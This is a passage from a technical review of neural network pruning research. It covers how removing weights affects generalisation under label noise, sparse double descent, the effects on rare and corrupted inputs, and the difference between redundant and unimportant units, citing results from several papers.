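LeNet is an exception. Pruning with weight rewinding reduced its error to 1.5%, which extended dense training could not match. The setup is close to Frankle and Carbin's original experiment, and the 0.3-point lead is about the size of the gain they reported. Jin and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that pruning mattered here because LeNet's training had no other explicit regulariser.

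### Wrong labels

The results changed when Jin and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. They used 13 combinations of network and noise level. Pruning to the best sparsity lowered test error on 11 of them and matched the dense network on the other two. Extended dense training did worse than pruning on nine of the 13. Some of the test errors were:

| Network and share of wrong labels | Dense | Dense, extended training | Narrower dense | Pruned |
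| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, 15% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, 30% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| VGG-16, 60% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-20, 60% | 40.3% | 39.9% | 25.3% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-32, 60% | 61.0% | 60.6% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| LeNet, 15% | 13.4% | 13.0% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, 15% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 26.2% |

Jin and colleagues report gains from pruning VGG-16 of 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points when 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels were wrong. (Their table implies about 37 points for the last, but they also list a second error rate for that pruned network, 27.9%, which fits 34.6 better.) Longer training recovered at most about three points of the gain. The narrower networks recovered much more, from about two thirds of it with 15% wrong labels to nearly all of it with 60%.

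The training loss shows that the gain came from no longer fitting the wrong labels. With 15% wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 had a loss of 0.03 on correctly labelled examples and 0.06 on mislabelled ones. A loss of 0.06 means that the network typically gave the wrong label a probability of about 94%, so it had memorised the errors almost as thoroughly as the correct answers. After pruning to the best sparsity, the loss on mislabelled examples was 3.28, a probability of about 4%, which is less than the 10% it would give by guessing among ten classes. The pruned network mostly predicted other labels for these examples. Its loss on correctly labelled examples rose only to 0.31.

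Jin and colleagues call this effect additional regularisation. It was largest in the network that had memorised most. At the same noise level, the much smaller ResNet-20 already had a loss of 2.63 on mislabelled examples before pruning, and pruning lowered its test error by only about half a point. The dense ResNet-50 had barely fitted the wrong ImageNet labels. Pruning slightly lowered its loss on them and hardly changed its test error.

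The two effects appear at different stages of pruning. Light pruning, with its extra rounds of training, lowers the loss on both correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. The network stops fitting the wrong labels only after heavier pruning. Between these stages, test error can rise, a pattern known as sparse double descent. The best sparsity falls in the first stage on the original datasets, but usually in the second when many labels are wrong. The original datasets also contain a few errors, such as a handwritten 5 labelled as a 3, and some of these were among the examples whose loss rose most under heavy pruning.

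Another experiment shows that a network can get this benefit without losing any weights. Jin and colleagues discarded the training examples that the pruned network got wrong, most of which had wrong labels, and trained a full-size dense network on the rest for the same number of steps. With 15% wrong labels, the dense VGG-16 reached a test error of 8.8%, compared with 12.4% for the pruned network. With 60% wrong labels, the errors were 17.8% and 25.5%. When they used an unpruned network to choose the examples, the error at 15% noise stayed at 18.1%, because that network had memorised nearly all the labels and so identified hardly any of the wrong ones. Pruning helped identify wrong labels, but a dense network trained on the remaining examples generalised better than the pruned one.

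The choice of which weights to remove also mattered less than one might expect. Removing weights at random gave a lower test error than removing the smallest ones on nine of the 13 noisy benchmarks, though not for VGG-16. Rewinding the remaining weights to their values from early in training helped too. With 15% of labels wrong, LeNet's error was 4.4% with rewinding and 10.0% without it, perhaps because rewinding undoes some of the memorisation. Part of the benefit under label noise therefore depends on how the remaining weights are retrained, even when the same share of weights is removed.

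The ImageNet evidence is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues write that the pruned ResNet-50 beat the narrower one by 0.36 points under label noise, but their table shows the narrower network ahead by 1.4 points.

### Matched comparisons in language and speech models

Jin and colleagues gave their narrower networks less training than their pruned ones. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison at a much larger scale in *Small LLMs*. They trained a language model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to roughly half its size, and retrained it on another 50 billion. They also trained models of the reduced size from random weights.

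Four of Xu and colleagues' pruning methods remove whole layers or channels, which leaves a smaller dense model. The models trained from scratch on only the 50 billion retraining tokens scored 4 to 9 points lower than the pruned models on average across eight benchmarks. When trained on all 250 billion tokens, they beat the pruned models for two of the four methods and trailed by at most 1.4 points for the other two. Most of the pruned models' lead therefore came from training that the larger model had already received. Xu and colleagues did not also train the full model for longer, so their results don't show whether pruning it improved anything.

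In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) pruned language models during their main training run. They compared each one with a dense model that was trained on the same number of tokens and had as many weights as the pruned model averaged over training. For example, a model might keep 100 million weights for the first quarter of training, lose them steadily until 20 million remain at the three-quarter mark, and then stay at that size. It would average 60 million weights, so its dense counterpart would have 60 million. In four pairs, with final sparsities from 20% to 80%, the sparse and dense models reached similar losses on held-out text.

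So the sparse model gets no bonus for its zeros. The formula that fitted both kinds of model is

loss = A / N̄^α + B / D^β + E,

where N̄ is the average number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are positive constants. Removing weights lowers N̄, so for a fixed amount of text it should make the loss worse. This is what one would expect if there is little overfitting to cure. The longest runs used 189 billion tokens from a collection of 198 billion, so even they did not go through the data a full time.

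The clearest case in which removing weights did help comes from a speech model. In *Pruning as Regularization*, Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal (2025) pruned Whisper-small, a published speech recogniser, without retraining it, so the original model is an exact control. Zeroing the smaller half of the weights in the decoder's self-attention cut the word error rate on difficult recordings from 11.64% to 9.26%. They had tried many components and sparsities on that same test set, so some of the improvement may come from selecting a lucky result. But with the same weights removed, error also fell from 20.99% to 18.45% on a collection of volunteers' recordings and from 6.43% to 5.79% on conference talks.

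Neither extra training nor recovery from a disturbance can explain these gains. It is still unclear whether overfitting was the problem, because Irigoyen and colleagues do not report Whisper's error rate on its training data. They also did not compare pruning with a change of equal size that leaves the weights non-zero, such as shrinking them all slightly. Pruning also helped only in specific parts of the model. Pruning 40% of the weights in the decoder's feed-forward layers raised the error rate to 52.63%, and pruning 40% of the whole model by magnitude raised it to 61.32%.

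### What removal itself contributes

For image classifiers trained in the standard way on mostly correct labels, permanently removing weights gives little or no benefit beyond what longer dense training provides. Bartoldson et al. and Jin et al. agree on this point, and each produced networks that kept or regained all their weights and did about as well as the pruned ones.

They disagree about what improves generalisation, if not the removal of weights. Bartoldson and colleagues credit the disturbance, which acts as a form of regularisation, whereas Jin and colleagues credit the extra training, which improves the fit to the training data. Extra training can't explain Bartoldson and colleagues' result, because they kept training times equal. The disagreement is probably due in large part to the difference in set-up. Bartoldson and colleagues' main networks had no weight decay or augmentation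 and already fitted every training example, so they had plenty to gain from a regulariser and no training errors left to correct. Once the researchers added standard regularisation, the disturbance brought almost no benefit, which is consistent with what Jin and colleagues found.

When many labels are wrong, having fewer weights does seem to help in its own right. A network that is narrow from the start is never pruned and gets no extra training, so neither disturbance nor longer training can explain its lower test error. It has less room to memorise. This network is fully dense, though, so it shares the pruned network's small number of weights but not its large fraction of zeros.

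Neither group tried returning the pruned weights to a network trained on wrong labels. A full-size VGG-16 memorised the wrong labels however long it trained, which suggests that the benefit of pruning would not last once the weights were returned. If temporary removal were enough, the case for a lasting effect of size would be much weaker.

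## When does more sparsity make generalisation worse?

In a network that has memorised wrong labels, moderate pruning can raise test error before heavier pruning lowers it. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured test error across the whole range of sparsity. They trained LeNet-300-100 on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after randomly shuffling 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels. They used iterative magnitude pruning with weight rewinding and removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round.

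### Four phases of pruning

He and colleagues divide the curve into four phases.

| Phase | Sparsity | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Low | Same as the dense network | Same as the dense network |
| Critical | Intermediate | Holds, then starts to drop | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | High, generally above 90% | Lower | Rises to a peak |
| Collapsed | Close to 100% | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

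Pruning can lower test accuracy while training accuracy holds steady, probably for the same reason as in ordinary double descent. It brings the network back to the interpolation threshold, where the network can still fit wrong labels in the training data but no longer smoothly, and this makes its predictions worse on similar test images.

With even fewer weights, the network can no longer fit the wrong labels. If 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are random, a perfect classifier would match only about 82% of the dataset's labels, so a drop in training accuracy to that level is a good sign. Generalisation collapses when the network has too few weights to fit the real pattern.

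More label noise moves the critical phase to lower sparsity, because memorising more random labels takes more weights. More noise also generally moves the sweet phase to higher sparsity.

Random pruning produced the same curve, so the dip in test accuracy does not depend on magnitude pruning removing the wrong weights. The curve also appeared with four retraining methods. When He and colleagues gave the pruned networks new random starting weights, the critical and sweet phases both moved to lower sparsity. At some sparsities these networks beat the "winning tickets" that kept their original starting weights, so either could look better in a comparison at a single sparsity.

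### The best sparsity depends on the starting size

In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) pruned networks of many starting sizes, again with 20% label noise. The table gives some of their results for three-layer networks on MNIST.

| Starting weights | Weights in the best pruned network | Sparsity | Test error before pruning | Test error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
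| 45,200 | 6,061 | 86.6% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 266,200 | 5,987 | 97.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| 885,000 | 10,196 | 98.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% |
| 8,841,000 | 17,094 | 99.8% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

The largest network started with almost 200 times as many weights as the smallest, but the sizes of their best pruned versions differed by less than a factor of three. The result was similar for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where networks that started with 128,000 to 24 million weights had 17,000 to 57,000 left in their best pruned versions. The best pruned networks did not fit all their training examples, which places them in the sweet phase.

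Pruning did not help the largest MNIST network, even though Arora and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its test error. That network was well past the interpolation threshold and had the lowest error of the unpruned networks.

Kuhn and colleagues found that the fraction of its weights a network needed predicted its generalisation gap, but the number of weights it needed did not. Here, the number predicts where test error is lowest much more consistently than the fraction does. These results do not conflict, because Kuhn and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways on correct labels, but neither quantity predicts well in both settings.

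### Restoring the pruned weights

Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks trained on correct labels kept the benefit of pruning after their pruned filters were restored. Under label noise, the benefit lasts only while the weights stay removed. Zheng He and colleagues trained pruned ResNet-18 networks for 160 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise, then restored the missing weights, starting from zero, and trained the whole network for another 160 epochs at a low learning rate. Networks from the sweet phase soon overfitted severely.

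He et al. use this result to argue against the explanation suggested by Bartoldson et al., that pruning steers training towards flat regions of the loss. If it did, a low learning rate should have kept the restored network near its sparse solution. Instead the network moved away, and the training loss fell steadily along the straight line from the sparse solution to the final one. The final solutions were also sharper than those of the original dense networks, and networks that had been sparser could reach sharper solutions.

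So the sparse solution was not a minimum of the full network's loss, and training had gone no further only because weights were missing. This is weaker evidence about flatness, because a network that has not fitted its wrong labels still has training loss to reduce, and gradient descent would reduce it even from a flat region. Flatness might still matter for Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, which already fitted every training example and so left the restored filters little to memorise.

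### Distance from the starting weights

He and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how far training moves the weights. They define the learning distance as

D = √(Σ (wᵢ,final − wᵢ,start)²),

where the sum covers all the original weights and a pruned weight has a final value of zero. Earlier work had linked overfitting to weights that move far from their starting values. For LeNet on MNIST, D peaked roughly where test accuracy was lowest and fell as accuracy recovered.

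D matched test accuracy less well on CIFAR. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell below the dense network's in the critical phase, but D did not rise above the dense network's value. He and colleagues suspect that rescaling is the cause, since the weights of ReLU networks with batch normalisation can change in size without changing the network's function.

Part of the fall in D also follows from its definition. A pruned weight adds only its starting size to the distance, however far it would otherwise have moved. If every weight were pruned, D would equal the norm of the starting weights, whatever happened in training. This cannot account for the peak on MNIST, but it makes a small D at high sparsity less informative. He and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis that fits the curve to some extent, and leave proving it to future work.

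### Does the dip appear with correct labels?

The main limit on sparse double descent is that He and colleagues demonstrated it with corrupted labels. When they pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR without label noise, no clear dip appeared. They suggest the dip may be too small to distinguish from random variation, or noise from pruning may offset it. They also suggest researchers may miss it because the critical phase is narrow and most studies test too few sparsities.

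In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) pruned two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, in 5,000 equal steps, fine-tuning after each one. They trained both on MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy stayed nearly constant for most of the process and then collapsed. For the fully connected network, this happened with less than 1% of the connections left on MNIST and about 1.2% on KMNIST.

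They report no earlier dip, and too few measurements probably don't explain its absence in these networks. But they used early stopping in the initial training, which may have hidden the dip. He et al. found that it mostly disappears when each network is judged by its best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Stopping training before a network memorises the wrong labels leaves less overfitting for moderate pruning to worsen.

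Pesce and colleagues describe the collapse as a phase transition, like the sudden loss of a connected path when enough links in a network fail. Near the critical density p_c, they fit accuracy as

A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ,

where p is the fraction of connections left and μ is a constant. They suggest that the behaviour is largely independent of architecture and dataset. That is a lot to infer from two small networks and two similar datasets, especially as the results for the fully connected network on KMNIST were too noisy for a reliable estimate of μ.

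They also found that whether a sparse network can learn depends on more than its density. When they shuffled a pruned network's connections but kept the number at each neuron the same, it could still learn, though less well than the original model, while networks with the same total number of connections placed at random could not.

### Rare and atypical examples

Overall accuracy can stay flat as sparsity increases while accuracy on particular kinds of data falls. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several sparsities, pruning them by magnitude during training. For each class, they tested whether pruning changed its accuracy relative to the overall average. They also counted the images for which pruning changed the most common prediction across the copies.

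| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some classes gained and others lost, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. The effect at 30% sparsity may be mostly chance. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 would show a "significant" change even if pruning did nothing. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, also changed the most common prediction for 2,019 images. The counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are far too high to be explained by chance or by the kind of change that rounding causes.

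Unpruned networks already did poorly on the affected images, classifying only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 affected and unaffected images. Classifying the image correctly required telling apart closely related categories, such as two kinds of crab, for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others.

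A changed prediction is therefore not always worse. Some of these images have more than one reasonable label, and a network that disagrees with a wrong label may be right. The class results are better evidence of harm because they measure accuracy.

There is a mathematical reason to expect pruning to harm some groups of examples more than others. Optimal Brain Damage assumes that the slope of the training error is zero for every weight once training has converged. The average slope over all examples can be zero even when the slopes for particular groups are not. Suppose a weight is 0.2, and the slope is 0.1 for a group with 90% of the examples and −0.9 for the other 10%, so that the average is zero. To a first approximation, deleting the weight lowers the large group's loss by 0.02 and raises the small group's by 0.18, leaving the average loss unchanged.

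*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies differences between groups in gradient size and in the Hessian as two key causes of unequal losses. It also presents a retraining method that largely mitigates them.

Jin and colleagues responded to this work by arguing that pruning harms particular groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity, and that shrinking a network in any way has the same effect. In their experiments with label noise, pruning a network and using a narrower dense one worsened the fit to much the same groups of training examples.

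The reply may well be right about the cause, but it does not cover everything Hooker and colleagues measured. Jin and colleagues grouped training examples by difficulty and compared training losses, while Hooker and colleagues compared test accuracy by class. Jin and colleagues also retrained their networks after every round of pruning, which could have made up for early drops in performance. If network size causes the harm, rather than the zeros themselves, anyone who prunes a network heavily still has to expect it.

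### Noisy and corrupted inputs

Pruned networks can also lose accuracy on images unlike those they trained on. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) define a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights they can remove, with retraining, before its test error rises by more than 0.5 percentage points. They measure it on ordinary test images and on versions with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions.

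| Network and data | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, average over corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

ResNet20's prune potential was close to zero under some kinds of noise, so almost any pruning did harm. VGG16 and WRN16-8, a wider variety of ResNet, looked equally prunable on ordinary images but differed by 15 points on corrupted ones.

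Part of the drop may come from the fixed tolerance of half a percentage point, which is small for a network that gets 40% of corrupted images wrong. Random variation can easily exceed it. However, Liebenwein and colleagues also compared the errors directly, and found that pruning ResNet20 increased error on corrupted images by up to about two percentage points more than on ordinary images.

Training with some of the corruptions recovered much of the lost prune potential, even for corruptions held back for testing. But the held-back corruptions were of the same general types as those used in training, so this might not work for an unexpected change. "Lost in Pruning" advises against pruning at all if the data may change unexpectedly.

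In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) found the same pattern in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Kim pruned the trained network once by magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained them.

| Sparsity | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 94.62% | 65.71% |
| 50% | 94.63% | 65.87% |
| 80% | 94.46% | 64.14% |
| 90% | 94.13% | 62.94% |
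| 95% | 93.38% | 61.52% |

Removing half the weights did not reduce accuracy. At 80% sparsity, accuracy fell by 0.16 points on ordinary images and 1.57 points on corrupted ones. In a separate comparison at 80% sparsity, a small dense network did much worse than the sparse ones on both kinds of image. This fits the view that the drop in accuracy comes from the network's reduced size rather than from the zeros themselves.

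Kim also tested whether a sparse network could replace a dense one in a working system. The system accepts confident predictions and sends the least confident 10% to a person for review. Kim set the confidence threshold using the dense network and kept it fixed for the sparse one. Across several architectures and datasets, 7–10% of the decisions to accept or review a prediction changed, even when accuracy was almost identical. A sparse ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern image classifier, was 0.45 points more accurate than its dense original but changed 9.7% of the decisions.

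For comparison, two networks that each sent a random 10% of images for review would differ on 18% of them. Changed decisions are not necessarily worse. Kim also cautions against attributing them to sparsity alone, since networks of similar accuracy often differ in confidence. Arora and colleagues found that their best pruned networks were less overconfident than the full ones. This is an improvement, but it would also move predictions across a fixed threshold.

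### New kinds of image

Sparsity does not always make generalisation worse when the test data differ from the training data. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, trained ResNet-50 on several kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and tested it on a kind it had never seen. They then froze the weights and used up to 100,000 steps to learn which ones to keep. Their method favours weights that the different kinds of training image push in the same direction.

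| Dataset | Dense | 20% sparse | 40% sparse | 60% sparse | 80% sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| DomainNet | 43.6% | 44.5% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 43.5% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 46.4% |
| Average | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 63.8% | 62.2% |

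Sazdar and colleagues report that accuracy peaks at 40–60% sparsity on all five datasets, but their table shows this peak on only two. On VLCS and TerraIncognita, accuracy falls from the start as sparsity increases. The gain on PACS is also uncertain, because they give the dense network's accuracy as 84.4% in another comparison.

Removing weights was not enough to produce the gains. Magnitude pruning never beat the dense network on either of the two datasets where it was tested, and at 80% sparsity its accuracy on PACS fell to 46.9%. Choosing weights by their agreement across kinds of image made almost no difference at low sparsity. The remaining explanation is that the gains came from learning the mask, which is extra training that the dense network did not get.

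### Correlations across a curve that changes direction

A single correlation between sparsity and generalisation can mislead when the relationship changes direction. On PACS, Kendall's τ between sparsity and accuracy is 1 from 0% to 40% sparsity, −1 from 40% to 80%, and 0.4 over the whole range. On OfficeHome, τ has the same values for the two halves of the range but is −0.4 overall. The overall correlations therefore support opposite conclusions, even though the pruning method and the five sparsities tested are the same and accuracy rises and then falls on both datasets.

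Under label noise, test accuracy falls with sparsity in the critical phase, rises in the sweet phase and falls again in the collapse. The sign of the correlation between sparsity and test accuracy therefore depends on which sparsities the researcher sampled. A correlation near zero could mean that sparsity has no effect, or that strong effects in opposite directions have cancelled out.

Pooling networks of different sizes makes this worse. At 95% sparsity, the smallest MNIST network in Arora and colleagues' table would have about 2,300 weights, fewer than half as many as its best pruned version. The largest would have about 440,000, about 26 times as many as its best version. A scatter plot would put both at the same sparsity, although further pruning would probably make the smallest network worse and the largest better.

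Networks that generalise better can also tolerate deletion less well. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained networks on 10,000 to 60,000 MNIST digits and switched off random neurons when testing them. With 10% dropout in training, more data lowered the test loss when fewer than about 60% of the neurons were off, but raised it when more were off. Ranking these networks by how well they survived the heavier deletions would therefore have placed the best generalisers last. The result may not carry over to weight pruning, because the deletions were temporary and removed whole neurons, and because the loss partly reflects overconfidence.

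## Does sparsity show that redundant features have been discarded?

A redundant feature is one the network duplicates elsewhere, while an unimportant feature is one whose removal barely changes the output. Researchers with opposing views of sparsity tend to confuse the two. Some think a sparse network has discarded its redundant features, while others think a network that still works well after heavy pruning must have many of them.

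### Redundant units and unimportant units

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, apply the distinction to single units, meaning neurons or convolutional filters. They call a unit prunable, in the sense of unimportant, if deleting it hardly changes the network's answers, and redundant if its activity is a linear combination (a weighted sum) of the activities of other units in its layer. This use of "prunable" has little to do with the prunability measure of Kuhn and colleagues, which concerns weights.

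They prove that each property can occur without the other. Take a network whose last hidden layer has one unit with activity u and an output weight of 1, so that the output is u. A second unit can join it in several ways without changing the output:

| Activity of the second unit | Output weights | Is the second unit redundant? | Is it unimportant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 1 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
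| v, unrelated to u | 1 and 0 | No | Yes |
| u | 50.5 and −49.5 | Yes | No |

In the last row, deleting the second unit changes the output from u to 50.5u, even though that unit only duplicates the first. The first two rows have the same output weights, and so the same sparsity, but only one of them contains a duplicate.

Casper and colleagues then trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They measured unimportant units by deleting units at random until 20% of the predictions on test images changed. They measured redundant units by counting the independent directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer's activity and treating any units beyond that number as surplus.

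On ImageNet, doubling the width multiplied the number of unimportant units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2, depending on the architecture. Since a factor of two would keep the share constant, unimportant units made up a larger share of the wider networks, while the share of redundant units stayed roughly the same. On CIFAR-10, the factors were 2.0 to 2.9 for unimportant units and 2.2 to 2.6 for redundant ones. The numbers of important and non-redundant units also rose with width, but more slowly.

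Casper and colleagues compared AlexNets that differed only in how their starting weights were drawn. As the networks widened, a small spread in those weights led to more unimportant units, and a large spread led to more redundant ones. Test accuracy held up as width increased in both cases. Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these trends.

The number of redundant units also grew in networks that had memorised random labels, more than doubling each time the width doubled. A network can therefore become more redundant without learning anything that generalises.

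### Two copies of one unit

Suppose two units have identical activity and their output weights must add up to 1. The weights could be 0.5 each, or 1 for one unit and 0 for the other.

| Cost of the output weights | Even split | Single unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 (sum of squares) | 0.5 | 1 |
| L1 (sum of absolute values) | 1 | 1 |
| Number of non-zero weights | 2 | 1 |

Splitting a weight across two identical copies of a feature, instead of putting it all on one, lowers the L2 penalty, leaves the L1 penalty unchanged, and increases the number of non-zero weights. A network trained with ordinary weight decay, which penalises the L2 norm, can therefore stay redundant without becoming sparse.

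The comparison changes if the penalty also covers the incoming weights. Suppose each unit is a ReLU with one incoming and one outgoing weight, and the products of the two must add up to 1. A single unit with both weights at 1 has an L2 penalty of 2. Two units with all four weights at about 0.71 have the same L2 penalty, so duplicating the unit no longer lowers it, but removing the duplicate doesn't lower it either. The L1 penalty is 2 for the single unit and 2.83 for the pair, so removing the duplicate does lower the L1 penalty.

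Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, gives a general reason for duplicates to form. Swapping two units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, and strong enough weight decay turns any symmetry of this kind into a constraint on the weights, which here makes the two units identical. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two units have output weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that sum is 0.52, and evening them out to 0.5 each lowers it to 0.50.

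The same theorem covers the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, where the constraint sets weights to zero. Large gradient noise can produce both zeros and duplicates even without weight decay, as in the stochastic collapse that Chen and colleagues studied. One training recipe can therefore increase both, so a rise in sparsity during training does not mean that redundancy is falling.

Rewriting a network's weights can also turn redundancy into zeros. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one unit's activity is a linear combination of other units' activities, those units can take over its outgoing connections. In a layer that feeds 50 neurons, this sets 50 weights to zero without changing any output on the training data. The redundant unit still computes its activity, but no later neuron receives it. The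 rewritten network is therefore sparser but contains the same features.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason why redundancy need not harm generalisation. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that measures a model's complexity by how many of its parameters affect its behaviour. Each linear dependence between units leaves some parameters free to vary, and these do not add to the model's complexity. The theory predicts that solutions with more free parameters of this kind generalise better. However, the prediction applies directly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks may not reach.

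### When many small weights carry one feature

A group of small weights can be essential even if each one is dispensable, like the 1,000 weights of 0.005 in the earlier example of a linear neuron. Small weights can also reduce noise. Suppose 400 units carry the same feature, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a neuron in the next layer averages them. Each weight is 1/400, or 0.0025, so all 400 count as zero under a cut-off of 0.01, yet deleting them would remove the feature. Using a single unit with a weight of 1 would preserve the feature but make the noise in the output 20 times as large.

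Something similar happens in real networks. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in a trained network's last hidden layer and silenced the rest, without retraining. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 neurons in that layer, about 100 were enough to classify almost every training image correctly. A linear formula could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity from those 100 almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise.

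The researchers call a subset of this kind a clone. The layer held about five clones, and they all helped. Beyond the size of one clone, quadrupling the number of neurons roughly halved the gap between the test error and that of an ensemble of 20 wide networks. Averaging more independent measurements of the same quantity reduces error at the same rate.

The clones finished forming late in training. The full network fitted all its training examples at about epoch 160. Over the next 20 epochs, each clone came to fit them on its own, while test error fell slightly. So in this case redundancy increased as generalisation improved, whereas we would expect it to decrease if training improved a network by discarding duplicates.

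Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with regularisation, chiefly weight decay, and only after training error had reached zero. Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had little effect on redundancy. These results may be compatible, because Casper and colleagues averaged linear dependence over all layers, while a clone must also fit the training data by itself.

Language models offer another reason not to assume that prunable weights are useless. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of a language model takes part in processing each input. They find that computation is generally dense, despite evidence that many weights can be removed with little loss of performance. Computation is denser when the model predicts rare tokens and often sparser when the context is longer. Some weights may therefore look unnecessary on average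 because the model uses them mainly for rare tokens.

### Superposition

A network can also represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the patterns overlap.

Two neurons can hold three features this way if the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
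- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activity by that feature's pattern and adds up the products. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the answer is exactly right. If A and B are both present, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

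Five of the six numbers in these patterns are non-zero, so the weights are dense, but no feature is a duplicate. Deleting the second neuron would make B and C indistinguishable. If each feature has its own neuron instead, the patterns become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and six of the nine numbers are zero. Sparsity rises from 17% to 67% because the features no longer share neurons, and the network has discarded none of them.

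Superposition can also create weights that serve no purpose. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how language models work internally, discusses "interference weights". These are connections between features that arise only because the features pass through a space with too few dimensions, like the readings of −0.5 above. They can be large even between features that never interact on real data, and they are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Removing them would make a model sparser and perhaps better, but it would not discard redundant features.

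### Does a wider network discard what it does not need?

If training discarded everything a task does not require, a wider network would end up with the same number of necessary weights as a narrow one. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*. They trained networks at widths from 0.1 to 5 times the standard, then removed the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until validation accuracy had fallen by 5%. They call the share of weights left at that point the effective density.

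| Width | Fully connected, expected if the necessary number is constant | Fully connected, measured | Convolutional, Adam | Convolutional, Adagrad | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% | 70.6% | 77.8% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 54.0% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 32.2% | – | – | – |

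(Adagrad, like Adam, is an optimiser. The fully connected networks learned MNIST and the others CIFAR-10.)

Schoots and colleagues conclude that the share of weights a network can spare is largely independent of its size. This holds for the ResNets, whose density (the share of weights they need) stayed between 53% and 55% over a 20-fold range of widths. It holds less well for the fully connected networks, the only ones to cover the full 50-fold range, because their density fell by more than half. The number of weights they needed still rose with width, from about 17,000 to 622,000, and the widest network after pruning was larger than the network of width 2 before pruning.

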